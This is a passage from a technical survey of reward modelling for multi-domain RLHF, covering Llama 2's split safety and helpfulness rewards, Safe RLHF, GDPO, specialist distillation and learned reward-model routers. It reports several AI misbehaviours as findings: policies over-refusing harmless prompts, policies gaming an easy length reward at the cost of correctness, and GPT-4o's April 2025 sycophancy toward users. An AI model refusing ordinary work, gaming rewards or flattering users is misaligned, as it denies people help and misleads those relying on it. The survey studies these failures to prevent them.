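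They concluded that the policies had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. As evidence, they tracked the reward of a 52-billion-parameter policy separately on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Its harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the human comparison data, so the reward model was scoring answers unlike most of those it was trained on. Its helpfulness scores were still well inside the normal range and had room to rise.

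Harmlessness was also easier to learn. A policy can score very well on red-team prompts by recognising and declining them, while being helpful takes a different skill for almost every request. The data added to the problem because crowdworkers chose the more harmful response, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what an excellent response would be. Bai and colleagues would have liked the policy to act as a "hostage negotiator" who explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it.

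Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. This changed the policy's training but not the reward model, so the improvement suggests that the reward model scored many ordinary prompts correctly and that the policy was carrying over behaviour it had learned on red-team prompts. The pooled reward model may also have contributed by scoring cautious responses too highly in borderline cases, and Bai and colleagues did not separate the two causes. To address the problem more fully, they planned to collect harmlessness data in which crowdworkers choose the best response.

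### How well accuracy predicts the policy

A reward model's accuracy predicts results well when the model is used to select among answers, but poorly when it is used for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* tested selection by having 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, and scores on its mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

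The same study used 17 of its reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Weak reward models produced weaker policies, but above a fairly low threshold, extra accuracy helped little. All the reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 raised the policy's average to about 60, the level of a comparable model trained directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

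Whether the reward model had been trained on similar prompts made a larger difference. Performance dropped significantly when a reward model trained on only one collection of preferences scored responses to prompts from another. Adding a domain to the policy's training without adding it to the reward model's therefore risks a similar drop.

The contrast between selection and training makes sense given how far each moves the policy. Aouad and colleagues give the conventional formula for the KL divergence of picking the best of $N$ answers as $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is only 1.8 for 16 answers. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, into regions where a static benchmark has no answers to test. Bai and colleagues found that their latest reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between answers from their early models, but on only 67% between answers from policies already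 trained with reinforcement learning. The later answers were better, which made them harder to tell apart. To address this, they collected new comparisons from the latest policy, retrained the reward model on old and new data together, and repeated the process.

Other comparisons found that a reward model's accuracy was a weak predictor of the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks that test whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. The benchmarks' rankings had correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 with results after PPO.

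In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason. They compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B. With RRM-32B, its average score across general tasks, science and mathematics, code, and instruction following collapsed, even though the reward rose steadily in both runs.

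The reward models differed in the reasons they wrote for their judgments. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to write lists. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts on one benchmark, 59% had a reason that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with the average quality of the policy at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter measure, which also required the right reason, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The study tested few reward models, and several were versions of Lai and colleagues' own method, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

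A policy's average score can also hide opposite effects in different domains. Lai and colleagues trained a policy on chat prompts using a reward model that had learned only to give the right verdict. The policy's score on a hard chat benchmark rose from 26.5 to 53.1, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3. With a reward model that had also learned to give the right reasons, the chat score rose to 59.5 and the mathematics score fell only to 64.2. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised a mathematics score by about 3 points but changed code results by less than 1 point. The smaller model had also encouraged longer answers. The paper concludes that such weaknesses affect the result more than the reward model's benchmark score does.

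### Interference in the policy itself

Training in one domain can make a policy worse in another even when every reward is correct. All domains share the policy's parameters, so an update that improves chat answers may make proofs worse. Comparing a policy trained on all domains with single-domain policies trained on the same rewards can reveal this effect.

*Modular Gradient Surgery* trained policies on mathematics, scored by a verifier, and chat, scored by a reward model. The policies trained on both together fell short of the best specialists. Training on one domain after the other also had problems. A Llama model trained first on mathematics and then on chat averaged 31.0 on the chat tests. In the opposite order it averaged −0.1, having lost most of what it had learned about chat. The researchers suggest that each stage affects the next because mathematics makes a policy's output less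 varied, while chat makes it more varied.

Their remedy changes the gradients. If the gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of two domains have a negative inner product, it removes the conflicting part of $g_i$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

In the two-parameter reward model for cautious answers, this would change the red-team gradient from (−0.4, −0.4) to (0, −0.4). Training on red-team prompts would then adjust only the interaction term and, to first order, would not affect ordinary prompts. The researchers apply the formula separately to each module of the policy's network, because two domains may conflict in one module and agree in another.

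For a Qwen model, this raised the chat average from 38.0 to 50.6 and the mathematics average from 58.9 to 60.0. For Llama, the chat average rose from 23.4 to 32.8, while the mathematics average fell from 34.1 to 33.5. The rewards and the mix of prompts stayed the same, so the recovered points had been lost in training the policy and could be regained without a better reward model.

*To Mix or To Merge* found much less interference in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and software tool use, all with verifiable rewards. The mixed model beat a specialist trained only on the relevant domain on six of nine benchmarks. It scored 73.4% on one mathematics competition, compared with 70.4% for the mathematics specialist, but was about 2 points behind the coding specialist on coding. Training it took 58% of the computing time needed to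 train five specialists and combine them by distillation.

The choice of domains is the most likely reason for the difference. Four of the five domains in *To Mix or To Merge* reward careful reasoning or correct actions, and the fifth, instruction following, was scored by fixed checks, so none depended on taste. The starting models also differed. The one in *To Mix or To Merge* had already been trained on 14 million examples, including over 4 million of chat, while those in *Modular Gradient Surgery* had no such training. Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

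Benchmark scores may also miss some interference. *To Mix or To Merge* tested how well its policies judged their own solutions after reading the full reasoning. The model scored 83.3 before reinforcement learning, the policy distilled from the specialists scored 81.0, and the mixed policy scored 58.1. Although the mixed policy had become better at solving problems, it had become much worse at judging its own solutions, which would matter if developers later used it as a generative reward model.

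### When chat training improves mathematics and code

*Where and What to Reward?* found that training on one domain can greatly improve performance in another. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no previous fine-tuning, on 5,000 prompts per run. The reward came from either a verifier or Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the RewardBench 2 leader. The table shows accuracy on mathematics (MATH500 and AIME) and code (HumanEval and MBPP), and win rates on chat (AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard).

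| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
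| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat prompts alone improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Verifier training still did better on AIME, which had the hardest problems, and on one of the two coding tests. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0% after chat training, so the gain was not only in answer formatting. Training with a verifier, however, improved chat far less than training with the reward model did.

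One explanation is that the reward model's scores partly reflect whether an answer is correct and well reasoned. Another is that a short period of reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already had, regardless of the prompts used. The coding results support the second explanation. HumanEval scores rose by about 24 points after training on either mathematics or chat, though the mathematics prompts contained almost no programming. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain on MATH500. The chat prompts also came from a varied collection rather than a narrow domain.

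Mathematics and chat showed little sign of interfering with each other here, although *Modular Gradient Surgery* used the same reward model for chat and found a good deal of interference. The mixed run, which included 2,500 chat prompts, scored 54.0 on AlpacaEval, compared with 46.4 for a run on 3,000 chat prompts alone, though the mixed run had twice as many training iterations. It is hard to tell why the two studies disagree, because they used different base models and algorithms (PPO in one and GRPO in the other).

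Training with the reward model instead of the verifier on the same mathematics prompts lowered the policy's score by just 1 point on MATH500 and 1.8 on AIME, even though the reward model scored only 78% in mathematics on RewardBench 2. Replacing the general reward model with a perfect judge of mathematics would have improved this policy very little. However, the runs lasted only 60 iterations, and a longer run would give the policy more time to find answers that the reward model overrates.

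## Separate rewards for separate domains, joined by a fixed rule

A developer who suspects that one reward model misjudges a domain can train another for that domain and write a rule for which score to use. Meta did this for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argued that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one reward model to judge both well. They trained a separate reward model for each.

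### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and recorded how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". They followed different guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and when judging safety they also marked whether each response was safe. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with 10% helpfulness data mixed in. That 10% helped most on pairs in which both responses were safe, which made up 47% of the safety data. In such pairs, the better response is presumably the more helpful one, so the safety model also has to judge helpfulness.

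The table gives the pairwise accuracy of the two models.

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 55.4 | 72.0 |
| OpenAI summaries | 71.7 | 75.5 |

Each model did better in its own domain. Touvron and colleagues suggest that a single model would have to both pick the better response and tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones, and that training two models makes the task easier. But they report no model trained on all the data together, so this can't be confirmed from the table. The safety model may have scored low on helpfulness because it was trained on so little helpfulness data.

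The helpfulness model was trained on a broader mixture of data and is the closest thing to a pooled model here. It scored 1.7 points below the safety model on Meta's safety test. About half of that difference came from an extra term in the safety model's loss, which trained it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Without the term, the safety model scored 63.7%, 0.9 points above the helpfulness model. A pooled model could use the same term.

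The pairs where annotators called one response significantly better give a stronger argument for two models. On safety pairs of this kind, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. Average accuracy across all pairs is much lower because many were nearly tied. The lower error rate, 5.7% instead of 10.1%, matters when the wrong response may be dangerous. But these results don't show that a pooled model with all the safety data would have done worse.

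### How Meta joined the two scores

During reinforcement learning with PPO, each answer received only one of the two scores. Both reward models' outputs first go through the logistic function, so they lie between 0 and 1. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, the rule is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

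Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe response. The threshold of 0.15 is meant to catch unsafe responses to the remaining prompts. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. If the same rates held on untagged prompts, the helpfulness model would score the other 45% of unsafe responses.

A tag on the prompt can turn a high score into a low one. In one example from Touvron and colleagues, a detailed answer about how Ponzi schemes work and how organisers set them up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The answer gets 0.21 if the prompt is tagged and 0.98 if it isn't. In another, a refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. Meta picked these two cases to illustrate the conflict between safety and helpfulness, so they don't show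 how common it is.

The rule can also rank answers to the same prompt in the wrong order. On untagged prompts, the two reward models may score different answers, although their scores have no common zero. Suppose an unsafe answer gets a safety score of 0.14 and a safe but useless answer gets a helpfulness score of 0.05. The rule uses these scores as rewards, so training favours the unsafe answer. A developer could prevent this by giving every answer under the safety threshold a reward below the lowest possible helpfulness score.

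After choosing the score, Meta reversed the logistic function and whitened the results, which leaves the reward model with wider score gaps more influential. The training loss affects those gaps. Meta tested a loss that required a gap up to 3 points wider for stronger preferences, and found that it pushed scores towards the extremes. Touvron and colleagues warn that PPO can be sensitive to such changes.

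Using two reward models did not prevent excessive caution either. As Meta added safety data to the fine-tuning, the policy became better at refusing offensive requests, but it also responded more cautiously to harmless prompts that contained sensitive words, such as one about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

### Harm as a cost with a limit

A developer can also use both scores for each answer, rather than choosing one, and adjust their weights during training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, does this with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Both models score every answer, so the design separates two qualities rather than two domains of prompts, though the conflict between helpfulness and safety is much the same in either case.

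The annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of the safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Asking two questions therefore made the labels more consistent before any reward model was trained.

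The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons, with the more harmful answer getting the higher cost. It also learns from the safe and unsafe labels. If $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, each answer adds this term to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big)$$

This gives the cost an absolute level, which comparisons alone cannot provide. A cost of zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, and a cost of 2 means an 88% probability that the answer is harmful.

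Dai and colleagues then maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit $c$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le c$$

To enforce the limit, they train the policy on $R - \lambda C$, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it keeps it:

$$\ln \lambda \;\leftarrow\; \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - c\big)$$

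If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points over the limit, one update raises λ to 1.08. The algorithm also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ. Helpfulness and harm have equal weight at λ = 1, and harm has a fifth of the total weight at λ = 0.25.

Over three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human evaluators also rated the final model far more helpful than the original. The multiplier accounts for only part of this improvement, because each round also used new preference data and the later rounds added new red-team prompts.

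A comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of adjusting the weight. The highest and lowest weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable weight when judged by GPT-4. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should lead to the same best policy, so some of the advantage may come from finding a better value than the seven tested, which included nothing between 2 and 5. Even so, an automatic search takes less compute than training a policy for every candidate weight.

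Dai and colleagues also trained a policy the conventional way, on a single overall preference for each pair of answers from the first round. This policy became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. This is some evidence against merging two standards into one label. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using two reward models instead of one, because the labels and the training objective also changed.

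The limit applies only to the average cost. Three answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −1.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though one answer in four is harmful. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. In the second and third rounds they lowered the limit to −3, which leaves a margin for such cases.

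### A reward model, judges and settings for each task

Safe RLHF applies the same λ to every prompt in a batch. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) object to using the same reward weights for every prompt because a mixture of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, for example, may suit safe prompts but lead to risky answers in dangerous situations. Their method, also from Meta, sorts prompts into tasks and gives each task its own reward model, checks and training settings.

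A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was fine-tuned on five tasks: general chat, following instructions, mathematics and code, engaging the user, and handling harmful requests. Training used only three reward models. The one for helpfulness covered chat, instructions, and mathematics and code, so even this design pools several domains.

To make scores comparable across prompts, they compare each answer $y$ with a baseline answer $\bar{y}$ to the same prompt:

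$$R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big)$$

If an answer scores 2.0 and the baseline scores 0.5, the result is 0.82, the estimated probability that a person would prefer the answer to the baseline. The result stays between 0 and 1, so one extreme score cannot dominate an update. However, a good answer will get a low result if the baseline is excellent.

Judges then check each answer for known weaknesses of the reward model. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and for code it runs the solution. In chat, language models check for false statements and needless refusals. In one version of the algorithm, an answer that fails any check gets a reward of zero, however high the reward model scored it.

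The training settings also vary by domain. Mathematics, code and instruction following have precise checks, so Xu and colleagues let the policy move further from its starting point and sample more answers per prompt in those domains. Chat has less reliable judges, so they limit the KL divergence more strictly there. Over-optimisation starts at different times in different domains, and training the policy with different limits partly solves this problem.

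The method beat ordinary PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 12.5% on Arena-Hard, 5% on HumanEval and about 2% on two mathematics tests. The version that did best at mathematics and code used a different optimiser from the one that did best at chat.

These gains are weak evidence for the value of separate reward models, because the method also changed the optimiser and added the judges. The coding results are the most informative. Under PPO, coding scores dropped sharply after a certain number of steps, but with the new method they kept improving. Xu and colleagues credit the judges, and code shared its reward model with chat throughout, so the improvement probably came from a program that ran the code. The method also adds up the gradients from all five tasks, using weights that the developer chooses, so the tasks can still interfere with each other inside the policy.

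### Verifiable and learned rewards for the same answer

Developers have since begun to use checks of this kind as rewards by themselves. Many now use a verifiable reward for mathematics and code, and a reward model or a written list of criteria for open-ended work. If each prompt has only one kind of reward, the two never have to be combined for the same prompt, and GRPO's normalisation removes the difference in scale. It is more difficult when an answer gets both kinds, as with a program that should pass its tests and also rest on sound reasoning.

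Suppose the policy writes two answers to a problem. One is correct but blunt, and gets 1 from the verifier and 1 from a reward model. The other is wrong but polished, and gets 0 from the verifier and 3 from the reward model. Adding the rewards gives totals of 2 and 3, so the wrong answer scores higher. Normalising each reward separately before adding them would give a tie. Counting the reward model's score only for correct answers gives totals of 2 and 0, so the correct answer scores higher.

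*ReCode* (2025) uses a condition of this kind for programming. Its policy gets one reward for the right format, one for passing the tests, and a learned score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The reasoning score counts only when the code runs successfully, because in a plain sum the policy could raise it without solving any more problems. If the learned score could be negative, a correct answer that got 1 for correctness and −2 from the reward model would total −1, less than the 0 for a wrong answer. Scores between 0 and 1, as in *ReCode* and *The Perfect Blend*, avoid this.

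*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers add several rewards together and then apply GRPO. With two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the totals may be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. GRPO's normalisation turns both pairs into −0.71 and +0.71, so training reinforces the better answer equally whether it satisfied one more requirement than the other answer or two more.

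GDPO, their alternative, normalises each reward within the group first, then adds the results and rescales them across the batch. Before rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41. GDPO still misses some differences between answers. If three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the normalised values are exact opposites and cancel when the rewards have equal weights, so GDPO produces no signal, and neither does GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe this case but expect GDPO to produce a signal.

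GDPO gave modest improvements over GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO's division by the standard deviation was removed instead, the model never learned the format.

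In the mathematics experiments, better normalisation did not stop the policies from favouring the easier reward. Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and, separately, answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, and the policies reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while their correctness fell. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made almost no difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint.

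Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
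| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination beat the original model's accuracy. The condition added 3 to 5 points, and the change in normalisation added about as much. The rewards here measure two qualities of the same answer, so the results apply to domains only where several rewards score one prompt. In those cases, a weight is a poor way to give correctness priority.

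Weights can also change during training. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model with GDPO and four rewards, one each for its verdict, discussion, efficiency and format. The format reward stopped improving after around 50 steps, while the model was still learning the others. Their method raises a reward's weight when the reward is below a target and lowers it, more slowly, when the reward is above. It did better than fixed weights. The method resembles the multiplier in Safe RLHF, but someone still has to choose the targets.

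### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A sum of rewards can fail even when each reward looks reasonable. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained the failure in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

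Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the ratings score the flattering one 1 higher. If the ratings are added to the main reward with weight $w$, the honest answer leads by $0.5 - w$. It stays ahead at a weight of 0.4 and falls behind at 0.6, although the main reward has not changed.

OpenAI did not publish its weights or a test of each change alone, so it is unclear how much the user ratings contributed. Offline tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that decided the release specifically measured sycophancy. Separating domains would not have helped much, since a request for advice can invite both honesty and flattery.

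### Specialist policies distilled into one

Developers can avoid combining rewards by training a separate policy for each domain. The mathematics policy trains only on rewards from a verifier, and the chat policy only on rewards from a reward model. Developers then merge these policies into one student model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), as in the recipes from DeepSeek, Nvidia and Kimi. *P²-MOPD* (2026) lists Xiaomi among the developers that use MOPD.

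The rule for joining the domains is simple: each prompt goes to the specialist for its domain. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, the training signal for each token $y_t$ is

$$\log \frac{\pi_{d(x)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A$$

Here $\pi_{d(x)}$ is the specialist for the prompt's domain, $\pi$ is the student, and $A$ is a signal from a reward for the whole answer. The logarithm is the same signal as in *RM-OPD*. It has the same unit in every domain, whatever reward the specialist was trained on, so the original rewards no longer need matching scales. The added reward also rewards the student for improving on the specialists. In most domains, the student matched or beat the strongest specialist.

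Domains can still differ in how much they contribute to training, because long answers supply more tokens and a specialist that has moved far from the student gives larger signals. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) lists several methods that correct for this by balancing the number of tokens, rescaling each domain's signal or changing the mix of domains during training.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for distilling specialists. The model's developers found it difficult to get good results in every domain from a single reinforcement learning run, even when they carefully tuned the balance of domains. This was their experience rather than a controlled comparison, and *To Mix or To Merge* found that a mixed run could match specialists with fewer resources when every domain had a verifiable reward.

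Running many specialists takes a lot of memory. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve with 250 billion parameters each, whose weights would fill 6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The developers keep all twelve in ordinary memory and load one at a time onto the accelerators. Only one specialist processes each answer, so adding specialists doesn't increase the computation per answer.

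The student also learns some domains better than others. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) measures how much of each specialist's improvement over the original model the student recovers. Distillation recovered nearly all of it in finance but worked poorly in medicine and tool use, where the specialists had learned from written examples instead of reinforcement learning. Starting the student from the specialists' merged weights improved the results substantially, with no extra training beforehand.

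Merging the specialists' weights may account for much of the benefit. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* cites a study in which averaging or adding the weights recovered most of the gains, and well-tuned distillation on the teachers' own text did as well as MOPD. If that holds more widely, training the specialists separately matters more than how they are combined. Each specialist still needs a good reward, because a chat specialist trained on a reward model that overrates flattery will pass that flaw on to the student.

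## Choosing a reward model for each prompt with a learned router

A fixed rule works only if someone has already sorted the prompts, as Meta did with its safety tags. A learned router sorts them itself, using the prompt and sometimes the answers to pick the reward model that will score the answers. Namgoong and colleagues proposed routers in 2024 to address both of their complaints about pooled reward models, the poor fit to some domains and the need to retrain whenever a developer adds a new domain.

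### RODOS, MoRE and ARLISS

They tested three designs, all built on DeBERTa-v3, a family of language models that process text but don't generate it. These models are very small by current standards, with about 185 million parameters in the base version and 435 million in the large version.

RODOS trains a separate reward model for each of the five datasets, and a sixth copy of the network learns which reward model should score a given prompt. With the base version of the network, the six copies have 1,110 million parameters in total.

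MoRE is a single reward model with 207 million parameters. Just before the output layer, it has several small networks, called experts, and a router that picks two of them for each input and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. The whole model trains on the pooled data, and the router learns which experts to use without anyone assigning them to domains.

Like RODOS, ARLISS has a router and separate specialists, but they are all LoRA adapters on one shared network. To score an answer, the network runs first with the router's adapter and then with the adapter of the chosen specialist. ARLISS needs only 197 million parameters, but switching adapters makes it slower than RODOS, at 0.19 seconds per input compared with 0.08.

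The training data contained 140,841 preference pairs. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of them, and OpenAssistant's ranked answers made up 4%. The table gives pairwise accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Reward model | Parameters (millions) | Anthropic | SHP | HellaSwag | Dahoas | OpenAssistant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, large | 435 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 99.8 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
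| Pooled, base | 185 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 50.2 | 99.8 | 73.1 | 69.5 |
| Pooled, base with LoRA | 187 | 61.5 | 62.4 | 49.8 | 99.7 | 72.3 | 69.1 |
| MoRE, base | 207 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 99.7 | 73.7 | 69.6 |
| RODOS, base | 1,110 | 63.3 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 99.9 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| ARLISS, base | 197 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 49.7 | 99.8 | 71.5 | 69.8 |

RODOS averages 70.03% accuracy, and the pooled model on the same network averages 69.48%. Namgoong and colleagues regard accuracies within about two points of each other as statistically similar, so by their standard neither model is better.

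Two of the five datasets could hardly have shown a difference between methods. Every method scores about 50% on HellaSwag, even RODOS, which has a specialist trained only on that dataset. This suggests a fault in the data or the training more than a poor fit between reward model and domain. On Dahoas, a set of model-written answers, every method scores above 99%. Among the other three, RODOS leads the pooled base model by 1.3 points on Anthropic and 2.0 on SHP, and trails it by 0.1 on OpenAssistant.

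The pooled model does better than RODOS at about the same total size. RODOS built from the smallest DeBERTa has 420 million parameters and averages 68.5%, while the pooled large model has 435 million and averages 69.7%. The OpenAssistant specialist in RODOS scored 69.6%, compared with 72.1% for a pooled model built on the same small network. This specialist probably had too little training data, since OpenAssistant supplied only 6,176 pairs.

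ARLISS is a better argument for specialists because it needs almost no extra memory. It beats the pooled LoRA model by 0.6 points on average and by 2.9 on SHP, the only gap between the two that exceeds the two-point threshold. Namgoong and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether any of this would improve one.

### What a sixth domain would cost

Namgoong and colleagues report that their methods cut training time by about 63% compared with the pooled large model, which takes 17,392 seconds for one pass through the data. RODOS takes 7,355 seconds, ARLISS 7,067 and MoRE 5,010, but the saving comes from the smaller base network that all three use. Training the five RODOS specialists takes a total of 4,929 seconds for one pass through all the pairs. A pooled base model should take about as long, because it would train on the same pairs. The RODOS router takes another 2,426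 seconds, so RODOS is roughly 50% slower to train than a pooled model on the same network.

Separate models could save time when a domain is added later. Suppose the new domain has as many pairs as SHP, whose specialist took 696 seconds per pass. The router has to learn to recognise six domains instead of five, and if its training time grows with the data, one pass takes about 2,760 seconds. The total is about 3,460 seconds for RODOS and, by the same reasoning, 3,310 for ARLISS. Retraining the pooled base model on everything would take about 5,630 seconds, so the saving is around 40%, not 63%.

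Most of the remaining time goes to training the router. Recognising a domain is much easier than judging answers, so a sample of the prompts would probably be enough. Training the router on a tenth of the data would bring the total for RODOS below 1,000 seconds. But the pooled model could also be updated faster, by continuing to train it on the new pairs mixed with an equal number of old ones, which would take about 1,400 seconds.

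A better argument for specialists is that adding one doesn't change the others, so an old domain can get worse only if the router starts sending its prompts to the wrong model. But a developer who continues training a pooled model has to recheck every old domain.

### LASeR: learning the choice during fine-tuning

RODOS trains each specialist for a known domain, so its router only has to recognise the domain. But someone who downloads several general reward models must find out which of them is best at what. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) does this while the policy is training. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

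LASeR chooses one reward model for each batch of 16 prompts. It describes the batch by a vector $c$, the average of the policy's internal representations of the prompts. An algorithm called LinUCB then picks the reward model $k$ with the highest value of

$$c^\top \theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}$$

The first term is the payoff that the router expects from model $k$ on such a batch. The second is large when the router has rarely tried model $k$ on similar batches, which makes the router more likely to choose it. The chosen model ranks answers that the policy has written, and the policy trains on the resulting preference pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without using the scores. The payoff is the negative of the policy's training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A low loss counts as a sign that the reward model ranked the answers clearly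 and consistently.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. LASeR averaged 76.3% on three reasoning tests. Choosing a reward model at random for each batch gave 74.7%, the reward model with the highest overall score on RewardBench gave 74.9%, and the one that turned out to be best gave 75.1%. A classifier trained on RewardBench to choose the reward model gave 74.6%, no better than random choice.

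The router's choices also made sense. On mathematics prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it used a Qwen reward model about half the time. On creative writing it more often chose two others, which beat the Qwen model by nearly 40 points on RewardBench's chat section. In the WildChat runs, however, every batch came from a single labelled category. The router was not given the labels, but its prompts had already been sorted by category, which would not otherwise be the case.

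### BayesianRouter: starting from a prior

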